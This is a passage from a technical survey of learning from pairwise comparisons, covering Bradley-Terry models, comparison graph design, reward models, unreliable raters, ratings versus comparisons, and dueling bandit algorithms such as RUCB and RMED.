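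The method discards much of the data, but Yang and Ma prove that it loses little accuracy. The largest error in the estimated difficulties is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people who answered each question. No method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors and factors that depend on how widely abilities and difficulties vary. Repeating the random pairing and averaging the results recovers some of the lost information. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) applies a different estimator, Rank Centrality, to the same pairs. Rank Centrality computes the scores from a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners.

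Cancellation fails when the candidates specialise. Suppose A solves 90% of coding tasks and 50% of writing tasks, while B solves 50% of coding tasks and 90% of writing tasks. A wins 90% of the discordant pairs on coding and 10% on writing. Overall, A wins 70% of the discordant pairs if three quarters of the tasks are coding, but only 30% if three quarters are writing. No single difference in ability describes these two candidates, because the result depends on the mix of tasks.

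A's share of the discordant pairs also depends on how much the candidates' successes overlap. Suppose A solves 80 of 100 tasks and B solves 50. If A solves every task that B solves, A wins all 30 discordant pairs. If B solves all 20 tasks that A fails, A wins 50 discordant pairs and B wins 20, so A's share is 71%. The 80% figure for independent attempts lies between these extremes.

### Why pass-or-fail results cannot form a cycle

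A wins more discordant pairs than B in both versions of that example, and this is no accident. Suppose both candidates attempt the same set of tasks. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the numbers of tasks they solve, and split each number into tasks that both solve and tasks that only one solves:

$$S_A - S_B = (n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{only A}}) - (n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{only B}}) = n_{\text{only A}} - n_{\text{only B}}$$

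The candidate with more discordant wins therefore always has the higher success rate. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on the same tasks is impossible, because it would require $S_A > S_B > S_C > S_A$. The proof uses only the recorded outcomes and doesn't assume independent attempts or a shared difficulty, so it also holds for candidates that specialize in certain tasks.

The same argument appears in the theory of voting. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The incomplete case* (2009) considers voters who approve or disapprove of each option, and proves that one option's margin over another equals the difference in their approval rates. Here each task corresponds to a voter, and solving it corresponds to winning that voter's approval. As *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022) recounts, the economist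 Ken-ichi Inada listed the conditions under which majority voting can't produce a cycle. One of them is that no voter ranks three options strictly from best to worst. This is always true of pass-or-fail results but not always of graded ones.

All the candidates have to attempt the same tasks, or the results can form a cycle. Suppose A fails only at geometry, B only at algebra and C only at statistics. If A meets B on algebra, B meets C on statistics and C meets A on geometry, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On an equal mix of the three subjects, they would all tie. Chance can also produce a cycle in a small sample if each candidate makes a new attempt for every opponent, because A's success rate against B may then differ from its success rate against C.

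Even without cycles, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank candidates wrongly. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, A solves numbers 1 to 50, B solves 1 to 41 and C solves 51 to 90. The discordant results are:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | First candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| B against C | 41 | 40 | 51% |
| A against C | 50 | 40 | 56% |

B solves one more task than C and beats it head to head, but the fitted worths are about 1.46 for A, 0.87 for B and 1 for C, so C ranks above B. B scores low because it loses to A nine times and never wins, as A solves everything B solves and a little more, while C wins many comparisons with A by solving other tasks. Strong stochastic transitivity also fails, since A's 56% win rate against C is far below its 100% against B.

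Moderate stochastic transitivity always holds on common tasks, so if A beats B and B beats C, A's share against C is at least the smaller of A's share against B and B's share against C. This is because A's lead over C is exactly its lead over B plus B's lead over C, while the number of discordant tasks for A and C is at most the sum of the numbers for the other two pairs. That limit holds because A and C can differ only on a task where A differs from B or B differs from C.

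### Training on successful and failed attempts

Robots produce many pairs of successful and failed attempts, which developers could use to build a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a robot rewarded only for completing a task may go a long time without feedback, so developers often add a reward at each step for apparent progress. A common way to estimate progress is to train a model on successful demonstrations, labeling each moment with the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed. Such a model may keep predicting progress after the robot has dropped the cup it was supposed to put on a shelf.

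*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tries two ways to correct this with failed and clumsy attempts. The first is to train the model to prefer a successful attempt to a failed one at the same task. The second uses comparisons between moments within a single attempt, called progress relations. For example, the moment after the cup falls should have a lower progress value than the moment before. An annotator can make that judgment without deciding what percentage of the task is complete.

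The preference training worked in the sense that the model learned to rank attempts. On 433 pairs of attempts that it had not seen in training, the model picked the successful one 95.0% of the time, averaged over ten simulated tasks. On the four tasks that the researchers then used to train robots, the accuracy was 98.3%. But this hardly helped the robots:

| Data for the progress model's final training stage | Average success rate during robot training | Success rate at the last test |
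|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Elapsed time and success–failure pairs | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Elapsed time and progress relations | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| Progress relations only | 8.3% | 17.9% |

All four models started from the same checkpoint, and the success–failure pairs came from the same pool of extra attempts as the progress relations. A control with the same mix of data but without the loss for progress relations averaged 19.1%, so the mix alone does not explain the gain. The results vary a lot between runs. Each average comes from five runs per task, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for the success–failure pairs and 8 for the best method. The researchers trained only one progress model of each kind.

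The experiment also doesn't test a reward taken directly from the ranking. The model had one output for ranking whole attempts and another for estimating progress, and the robots' rewards came from the second. Learning to rank attempts changed the network that both outputs share, but evidently didn't improve the estimates at each step, probably because the outcome of an attempt doesn't show when things went wrong. A failed attempt may contain forty good steps and one bad one, and a successful attempt may include a drop and a recovery.

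The last row of the table shows that comparisons between moments are also not enough on their own. The model trained only on comparisons was better than any other model at ordering the moments before and after a loss of progress, and was correct in 59% of cases. But its estimates varied by only 0.002 within an average attempt, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they added almost nothing to the reward. The labels based on elapsed time supplied the missing scale.

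Real robots also learned faster with the full system. After 30 minutes of training, they succeeded at 60.0% of precise insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, compared with 37.8% using a competing reward model called Robometer. This comparison is less informative about the type of label because the two systems also differ in other ways.

*Robometer* (2026) combines progress labels, success labels and comparisons of whole attempts. For the comparisons, it uses a network that watches both videos at once and picks the better one, instead of the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which scores each video separately. On unfamiliar data, this raised the agreement between the model's ranking and the correct one from 0.33 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't conflict with the log-odds formula, which describes how often candidates win, not which network best recognises a success on video.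 However, the joint network's choice can depend on the order of the videos, while separate scores can't. When Nie and colleagues used the joint approach, their model picked the successful attempt 92.6% of the time if it came first and 99.3% if it came second.

The choice of pairs also matters. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a random success and a random failure may differ in the layout of the scene or the stage of the task, so a network can learn to separate them by cues unrelated to the outcome. They therefore match each successful segment with the most similar-looking failed segment from the same task, close to the moment when the failure began. A network that predicts the consequences of actions learns to distinguish the two, and then penalises the robot's policy for actions that seem to lead away from success. The resulting policy averaged 98.4% on a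 set of simulated tasks, against 97.2% for a related method trained only on successes. The gain can't be credited to the matching alone, because the method also added failures to the earlier training and changed how the policy learns.

Such matching is harder outside a simulator. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) applies a Bradley-Terry loss to successful and failed histories from hospital records and tutoring software. The full method, which also weights individual decisions by their importance, did better than earlier methods on three medical datasets and one from education. But each patient has only one recorded course of treatment, so a success and a failure have to come from different people. Differences in the difficulty of their cases then don't cancel out, and a treatment may look worse simply because doctors gave it to sicker patients.

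## How many comparisons are needed, and how they compare with ratings

Even when two options are compared fairly, the worse one can win more often in a short run of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to avoid this depends mainly on how often the better option wins.

### One pair

Suppose A beats B with probability $p$, and a learner records A's share of wins, $\hat p$, over $n$ independent comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that this share is wrong by $t$ or more:

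$$P(|\hat p - p| \geq t) \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

B can win at least half of the comparisons only if the share is wrong by at least the margin, $p - \tfrac12$. Setting $t$ to the margin and the right-hand side to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2}$$

The number of comparisons needed quadruples when A's margin over 50% is halved. It is about 30 if A wins 75% of the time, 740 if A wins 55%, and 2,050 if A wins 53%, as it does against B in the first section's matrix.

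Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate because it covers errors in both directions and holds for every value of $p$. An exact calculation for a correct majority gives about 270 comparisons at 55% and 9 at 75%. But a learner rarely knows the margin in advance, and labels are rarely independent. A hundred labels from one person who misread the instructions provide much less information than a hundred labels from different people.

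Testing every pair separately soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, and if the better option in each wins 55% of the time, it would take about 12 million comparisons to be 95% confident of identifying the better option in every pair. A model that gives each option a score needs far fewer, because comparing A with B also provides information about every option that has been compared with either of them.

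### Which pairs to compare

How far this information spreads depends on the comparison graph, in which each option is a point and a line joins any two options that have been compared. As discussed in the first section, the scores are on the same scale only if the graph is connected, so that a path of comparisons links any option to any other.

Connected graphs can still differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose an experimenter has 9,900 comparisons to spend on 100 options that are in fact equally good. After $m$ comparisons of an evenly matched pair, the estimated gap in a Bradley-Terry model has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{m}$. The experimenter could arrange the options in a chain and compare each one only with its neighbours, or could use one of three other designs:

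| Design | Comparisons per pair that meets | Standard error, options 1 and 2 | Standard error, options 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| Every option against option 50 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Each option against 20 random opponents | about 10 | about 0.21 | about 0.21 |
| Every pair | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the chain, the errors of 99 links add up between the two ends. If the estimated difference between two equally good options at the ends is off by one standard error, one of them looks like an 88% favourite, compared with 55% if every pair meets. Even for neighbours, the chain is no more accurate than comparing every pair. When every pair meets, options 1 and 2 meet only twice, but each also meets the same 98 other options, and these indirect comparisons make up for the few direct ones.

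*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* turns this into a general bound. It studies the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method on the hardest set of scores. For $d$ options and $n$ comparisons fixed in advance, maximum likelihood satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat s - s\|^2 \leq C\,\frac{d}{\lambda_2\, n}$$

where $C$ depends on the noise, the link function and the range of the scores. The design enters through $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

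$$\lambda_2 = \min_v \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

The sum runs over all comparisons, and $v$ is a pattern of errors in the scores whose entries sum to zero and whose squares sum to 1. An error affects the predicted labels only if it changes the gap between two options that were compared, so $\lambda_2$ measures how detectable the hardest-to-detect pattern of errors is. In a chain, this pattern changes gradually from scores that are too high at one end to scores that are too low at the other, so the gaps between neighbours are almost right. If the graph is disconnected, $\lambda_2$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

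For 100 options, $\lambda_2$ is about 2,000 times smaller in the chain than in the design where every pair is compared. That ratio overstates the chain's disadvantage, since the average squared error in the example is only 34 times larger. The same work also proves lower bounds that no method can beat, and *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, by Lee and Courtade, later improved them.

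The design also affects whether a finite fit exists. Hunter's condition, given in the second section, requires more than a connected graph: however the options are split into two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other. A chain fails this condition if one side wins every comparison on any link. With 10 comparisons per link and evenly matched options, at least one of the 99 links fails in this way 18% of the time. If the experimenter instead spreads the same 990 comparisons over random pairs, so that each option takes part in about 20, the most likely failure is that at least one option wins or loses every time, which has a chance of about 1 in 5,000.

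All these figures assume that the options are close in quality. The information a comparison gives about the size of the gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one side wins, so a pairing that one side wins 99% of the time provides only 4% as much as an even one. Eight such comparisons are enough to find the better option, but measuring the gap takes many more. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* therefore has to assume a limit on the scores, because the worst-case error is infinite without one. For the same reason, an experimenter who compares everything with one benchmark should choose a benchmark of middling quality.

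Comparing every option with a single benchmark may also fail to reveal the full order. Suppose any better option beats any worse one 75% of the time, however far apart they are. Comparisons with option 50 then show which options are better than it and which are worse, but not the order within either group. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that, with unlimited data, a connected comparison graph is enough to recover the order under models with a known link function, such as Bradley-Terry. It also shows that a connected graph may not be enough under broader models, especially if a large group of options are never compared with each other. Comparing many different pairs therefore also protects against a wrong link function.

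### Margins and connectivity in reward models

A reward model has to rank answers that no one has compared, so connectivity has to be defined more broadly. Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity measure $\lambda$ that is low if two candidate scoring functions can make nearly the same predictions on the training pairs but differ a lot on the answers that matter. For example, a dataset of safety comparisons may provide little information about which of two recipes is clearer. For a plain list of options with one score each, $\lambda$ is equivalent to $\lambda_2$.

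They combine connectivity with the margin, which here means the true gap between two answers' scores. A learned model orders a pair correctly if its error in the gap is smaller than the gap itself. Large errors are rare if the average squared error is small, which gives a bound for any threshold $k > 0$:

$$\text{accuracy} \geq \Pr(\text{margin} \geq k) - \frac{D\,c_n}{k^2 \lambda}$$

Here $D$ is a constant, and $c_n$ grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks with more data. The bound assumes that the model can represent the true scores.

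Simulations with 16 items mostly agreed with the theory. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, made the order much easier to learn from few comparisons. Choosing nearly all the losing answers from the worst or the best available lowered connectivity and accuracy. But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and choosing losing answers to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

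Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but gives higher accuracy than both safety-focused datasets, which is consistent with connectivity mattering. But HH-RLHF has slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF, despite nearly four times the connectivity and a slightly larger margin. UltraFeedback also has the advantage of matching the test. Four datasets are too few to show how much each factor contributes, and the test labels treated as correct came from another reward model.

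### Careless and hostile raters

Bad raters raise the number of comparisons needed. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time among attentive raters, but a fifth of all raters click at random. A's observed win rate falls to 70%, and the number of comparisons given by Hoeffding's inequality rises from 30 to 47. If that fifth instead reverse their answers, the win rate falls to 65% and the number rises to 82.

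When some raters click at random, collecting more labels makes up for the lost precision but does not remove the bias in the scores. If a fifth of raters do this, no option can win more than 90% of the time. A true win rate of 99% appears as 89%, which cuts the fitted gap between the two options' scores by more than half, while the gap for a 75% win rate shrinks by only about a quarter. Random clicking can also change the order of the options if these raters judge some options more than others. Suppose A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. If half of the raters who compare A with C click at random, A's observed win rate falls to 65%, so B wrongly looks better than A.

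Platforms often catch bad raters with test questions that have known answers, but these cost money and don't exist for every task. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead estimate each rater's reliability from the same comparisons as the scores. Rater $s$ has a reliability $\beta_s$ between −1 and 1, and prefers option $i$ to option $j$ with probability

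$$P_s(i \succ j) = \sigma(\beta_s(s_i - s_j))$$

A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0 describes someone who clicks at random, and −1 describes someone who reverses every preference. The method starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. It first updates each rater's reliability, using the current score of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one, $d_i$, in each of the rater's comparisons:

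$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

The weight $\kappa_i$ is 1/4 when the current model gives both options equal probability, and it falls as the two probabilities move apart. Suppose a rater has judged ten pairs whose scores currently differ by 1, and every weight is 1/4. Choosing the higher-scoring option six times gives a reliability of 0.4, five times gives 0, and four times gives −0.4. The method then refits the scores, giving reliable raters more weight and reversing the labels of raters with negative reliability.

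This works only if most of the information comes from honest raters. Reversing the sign of every score and every reliability fits the labels equally well, so we can't tell from the comparisons alone which group of raters is honest.

On real data the gain was small. In a dataset of 250,249 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two faces is older, the fitted scores put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, against 79.0% for plain Bradley-Terry. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, so there was little left to correct. On 11,763 judgments about which of two passages is harder to read, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, but an older method called CrowdBT did slightly better, at 70.0%.

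The difference was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data until they made up 44% of all workers. Plain Bradley-Terry got substantially worse, while the new method stayed among the best. An earlier method with the same formula for reliability did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from modelling reliability at all. The new algorithm's main advantage was speed, as it took 7 seconds on the face data instead of 83. In simulations without hostile raters, methods that estimate reliability did slightly worse when labels were scarce, because they have more numbers to estimate.

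Many preferences have no correct answer, unlike questions about age or reading level. If a minority of raters want short replies from a chatbot and the majority want long ones, this model would give the minority low or negative reliability, although none of them has made a mistake.

### Do people compare better than they rate?

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested the claim with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose between two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons to see which group made more errors.

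| Task | Items | Errors, comparing | Errors, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 10 | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 8 | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
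| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 20 | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so errors in those tasks are disagreements between people. The difference for taglines is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference for distances is not. People evidently do not compare two distances by estimating both and picking the larger.

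A comparison took much less time than a rating for spelling (36 seconds versus 66) and distances (11 versus 19), about as long for ages and piano notes, and longer for taglines (50 versus 34). These times favour comparisons less than they appear to, because the items came in pairs and people who compared therefore gave half as many answers. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* confirm this, with five comparisons per person for the ten taglines.

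Ratings can be the better choice even when comparisons produce fewer errors per judgment, because each rating contains more detail. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves that, with a well-mixed design, the error in the scores shrinks at the same rate for both methods as labels accumulate, so the better method depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, not on the number of labels or options. If people compare by silently rating both options and reporting only which is higher, it takes about 57% more comparisons than ratings to reach the same accuracy for options of similar quality. Comparisons need fewer labels only if comparing directly reduces the noise by more than about 20%. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a small trial on items with known answers before choosing a method.

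A smaller and more recent study found less difference in speed. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to judge how well captions described images, with ten questions of each kind:

| Judgment | Agreement between raters | Average gap in quality | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 85% | – | 10.2 s |
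| Comparing captions of different images | 95% | 2.57 | 9.5 s |
| Comparing captions of the same image | 90% | 1.16 | 9.5 s |

The agreement figure for ratings comes from converting them into comparisons and leaving out ties. The gap is the average difference between the two captions' ratings in an existing dataset. Many of the comparisons were easy, particularly those between different images, which makes the higher agreement less impressive. Without the slowest participant, the average times would be 9.0, 8.9 and 9.1 seconds. Reading two captions takes longer than reading one, which may cancel the time saved on the decision. Minni and colleagues cite a study of paintings where the saving was much larger: a comparison took 10 seconds and a rating took 27.

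They also trained one model on about 12,500 ratings and another on the same number of comparisons. The ratings model ranked new captions slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.80. However, the comparisons came from averaged ratings in the dataset, so the experiment tests how much information the labels hold rather than how reliably people provide them.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports stronger results for ratings. Its method learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and was tested on six simulated robot tasks against an earlier rating method and three methods that use comparisons. With equal numbers of labels, it reached significantly higher final rewards than all four other methods in four of the six tasks. Using equal numbers of labels arguably favours comparisons, since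 each comparison requires a person to watch two clips. But a program produced the labels from the true reward, so the ratings had none of the inconsistency that makes human ratings difficult to use.

Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate robot movements. The participants used between 4 and 12 rating levels and often rated movements with similar true rewards differently, but the method still worked. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody in this study made comparisons, so it doesn't show whether rating is easier than comparing. The paper cites White and colleagues (2024), who found that people reported less effort and more success when giving ratings than when making comparisons.

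Comparisons can also take less effort to collect if people judge groups. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that sorts a robot's movements into clusters and lets users compare whole clusters. In a test with experts, it collected 86.7% more preferences than showing one pair at a time. The gain in information is probably smaller, because preferences that come from the same judgment are not independent.

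### Using both

Ratings can supply the absolute level that comparisons leave out, and comparisons can separate the many good options that get the top rating. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary option of neutral quality. The model estimates the neutral option's score along with the others, so ratings and comparisons both help place the options on one scale.

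In simulations with 100 options, all mixtures of ratings and comparisons performed about equally well when the two cost the same and every option mattered equally, with comparisons alone slightly ahead. A mixture was clearly better when comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings, a few options were far better than the rest, and accuracy at the top counted most. In that setting, the learner first collected ratings and then spent most of its remaining budget comparing the options that had done well, which is a simple case of the adaptive methods in the next section.

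Suppose two excellent options lie 5 and 8 points above neutral on a logistic scale. Users would like the first 99.3% of the time and the second 99.97% of the time, so like-or-dislike ratings hardly separate them. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 95% of the time. Comparison labels are more expensive, and ratings help to avoid wasting them on pairs of mediocre options.

In the most favourable case, a weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either kind of label alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each kind at least a tenth of the budget worked about equally well. This case had the largest budget, enough for 100,000 ratings or 12,500 comparisons, and the model was also given which of five clusters each option belonged to. Fageot and colleagues chose how many ratings each comparison counted as, and the time measurements above don't support a general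 ratio of three or eight.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, looked beyond these two kinds of label. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly robot movement and driving:

- ratings of a segment from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations of expert behaviour
- corrections that improve on a given segment
- descriptions, which assign a value to a type of situation and action
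- comparisons of two such descriptions

The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, usually with 10,000 labels, and then trained a policy on that reward. Other kinds matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. The two based on descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Adding noise reduced the correlation with the true reward more for rewards learned from ratings and comparisons than for those learned from descriptions.

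These results are weak evidence about which kind of feedback to ask people for. Each simulated description contained the average true reward of a cluster of situations, a number that people would find hard to give. The noise in ratings and comparisons came from the same formula, so the experiment could not show whether people make fewer mistakes when they compare than when they rate. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind in one running task, but in a walking task it did no better than the average single kind.

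## Choosing which two options to compare next

An experimenter who fixes every comparison in advance will use many of them on options that earlier results have shown to be poor. A learner can avoid much of this waste by choosing each pair based on the results so far. The choice matters most when the judges are real users, because a search engine has to show people bad results to test a bad ranking.

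### The dueling bandit and its regret

In the dueling bandit problem, a learner has $K$ options but does not know their preference matrix. In each of $T$ rounds it picks two options, which may be the same option twice, and sees which one wins. The basic theory assumes a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. This is a weaker assumption than a full order from best to worst. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) built 64 simple search rankers from a public dataset and found that, for every subset size, more than 97% of random subsets had a Condorcet winner. The share with a full order fell quickly as the subsets grew, because some rankers beat each other in a cycle (discussed in a later section).

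Regret measures how much worse the chosen options are than the best one. If option 1 is the Condorcet winner, option $i$ falls short by $\Delta_i = P(1 \succ i) - \tfrac12$. When the learner compares $i$ with $j$, the two usual measures for that round are

$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{\Delta_i + \Delta_j}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{weak}} = \min(\Delta_i, \Delta_j)$$

Many papers use "strong regret" to mean the average of the two shortfalls, but the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses it for the larger one.

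*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) gives a preference matrix for six ranking functions from a real search engine. The best beats the second 55% of the time and the fifth 61% of the time. Comparing the second with the fifth therefore gives an average regret of 0.08 and a weak regret of 0.05. Comparing the best with the fifth gives an average regret of 0.055 and a weak regret of zero.

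The right measure depends on what users do with the two options. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, give the example of a food delivery app, where a customer is satisfied as long as their favourite restaurant is shown. Weak regret fits that case. Average regret fits a search engine that mixes the results of two rankers into one list, because every result from the worse ranker replaces a better one.

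Average regret is zero only when the learner compares the Condorcet winner with itself, which in practice means showing users the best option and no longer testing. The learner gains no information from this comparison, because an option beats itself half the time whatever the preference matrix looks like. An ordinary bandit doesn't have this problem, because each pull of the best arm also measures it again. In a dueling bandit, a learner that settles too early on the second-best option and keeps comparing it with itself incurs regret in every round and never receives a label that could reveal the mistake.

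One solution is to explore first and then commit to one option. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain, this can work if the learner explores until its chance of having picked the wrong option is at most $1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. If it did pick wrongly, it loses at most 1 in each of at most $T$ remaining rounds, so the mistake adds at most 1 to the expected regret. However, the learner has to know $T$ in advance. If it guesses too high, it explores for longer than necessary, and if it guesses too low, it may have to start again.

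### Relative upper confidence bound, step by step

Zoghi and colleagues' algorithm, relative upper confidence bound (RUCB), doesn't need to know $T$. It keeps a table of wins. Suppose three options have met 200 times in total, with these results:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60 | 40 |
| **B** | 40 | – | 30 |
| **C** | 10 | 20 | – |

For each pair, the learner computes an optimistic estimate of the chance that $i$ beats $j$:

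$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$, $n_{ij}$ is the number of times they have been compared, $t$ is the current round and $\alpha$ controls how optimistic the estimates are. Zoghi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.51$ in their experiments. In round 201, that value adds 0.16 to the win rates for A and B, which have been compared 100 times, and 0.23 to the win rates for the other two pairs, which have each been compared 50 times. An option's estimate against itself is always 0.5.

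| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| **B** | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| **C** | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The learner then chooses the pair in two steps:

1. It finds every option whose estimates are all at least 0.5, since any of these could still be the Condorcet winner, and picks one of them at random as the champion. C is out because its estimate against A is only 0.43. A and B remain.
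2. It picks the opponent with the highest estimate against the champion. If A is the champion, the candidates are B at 0.56, A itself at 0.50 and C at 0.43, so A meets B. If B is the champion, A has the highest estimate and the pair is the same.

Both steps use an optimistic estimate of the chance that the option under consideration wins. This makes it easy for an option to become champion in the first step and for a rival to be chosen as its opponent in the second. The algorithm compares the champion with itself only when every rival's optimistic estimate against it has fallen below 0.5.

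If A keeps winning 60% of its comparisons with B, B's estimate falls below 0.5 after about 200 more comparisons. The learner then compares A with itself, and regret stops growing for a while. But $t$ keeps rising while $n_{ij}$ stays the same, so B's estimate slowly climbs back to 0.5 and the learner compares A with B again. Keeping B's estimate below 0.5 requires at least $51 \ln t$ comparisons between A and B, which is about 470 by round 10,000 and 705 by round 1,000,000. If the observed win rates equal the true ones throughout, total average regret after a million rounds is about 60. It would have been 50,000 if the learner had compared A with B in every round.

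In simulations with 16, 32 and 64 of the search rankers, where a model of user behaviour generated the clicks, RUCB had 5 to 10 times less regret by the end than SAVAGE, a strong earlier method that needs to know $T$. It also did far better than Beat the Mean, another earlier method. RUCB's guarantee requires only a Condorcet winner. The bound for Beat the Mean includes a factor of $\gamma^7$, where $\gamma$ measures how far the matrix departs from strong stochastic transitivity. For the 64 rankers $\gamma$ was 47.3, so this factor was about 500 billion.

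### The least possible regret

The 2013 proof for RUCB allows for some regret from every pair of options, so the bound grows like $K^2 \log T$. With 64 options there are 2,016 pairs but only 63 options to rule out, which suggests $K \log T$ should be enough. Komiyama and colleagues report that a later version of RUCB, with an added randomisation step, achieves this rate.

They also prove how much regret is unavoidable. To rule out option $i$, the learner needs evidence that some other option $j$ beats it. Each comparison of the two provides an average amount of evidence $d(p_{ij}, \tfrac12)$, the KL divergence between the true preference probability and a fair coin. The learner has to keep its chance of wrongly dismissing the best option down to about $1/T$, and that takes about $\ln T / d(p_{ij}, \tfrac12)$ comparisons. Choosing the cheapest $j$ for each $i$ gives the lower bound:

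$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{\ln T} \;\geq\; \sum_{i \neq 1} \; \min_{j \text{ beats } i} \; \frac{\Delta_i + \Delta_j}{2\, d(p_{ij}, \tfrac12)}$$

The bound covers every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on all matrices with a Condorcet winner. This condition excludes an algorithm that always plays option 1 and happens to be right. The bound stays the same even if the learner knows that the options have a full order.

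In the example with A, B and C, ruling out B adds at least $2.48 \ln T$ to the regret, and ruling out C adds at least $0.78 \ln T$. These add up to about 45 after a million rounds, so the regret in the idealised RUCB run was not far from the lowest possible.

Comparing an option with the Condorcet winner usually rules it out with the least regret, but Komiyama and colleagues construct an exception. Option 1 beats each of three rivals 60% of the time, while each rival loses to one of the other two 90% of the time. Ruling out a rival by comparing it with option 1 incurs regret of $2.48 \ln T$. Comparing it with the rival that usually beats it incurs twice as much regret per round, but takes so many fewer rounds that the total falls to $0.27 \ln T$, because the outcome is more lopsided.

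The RMED algorithm adds up the evidence against each option and keeps testing those that could still plausibly be the winner. It was the first algorithm to match the lower bound on regret, including the constant. The simplest version matches the bound when comparing each rival with option 1 rules that rival out with the least regret. A refined version also looks for other opponents that would rule a rival out with less regret.

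### Random draws and winners that stay

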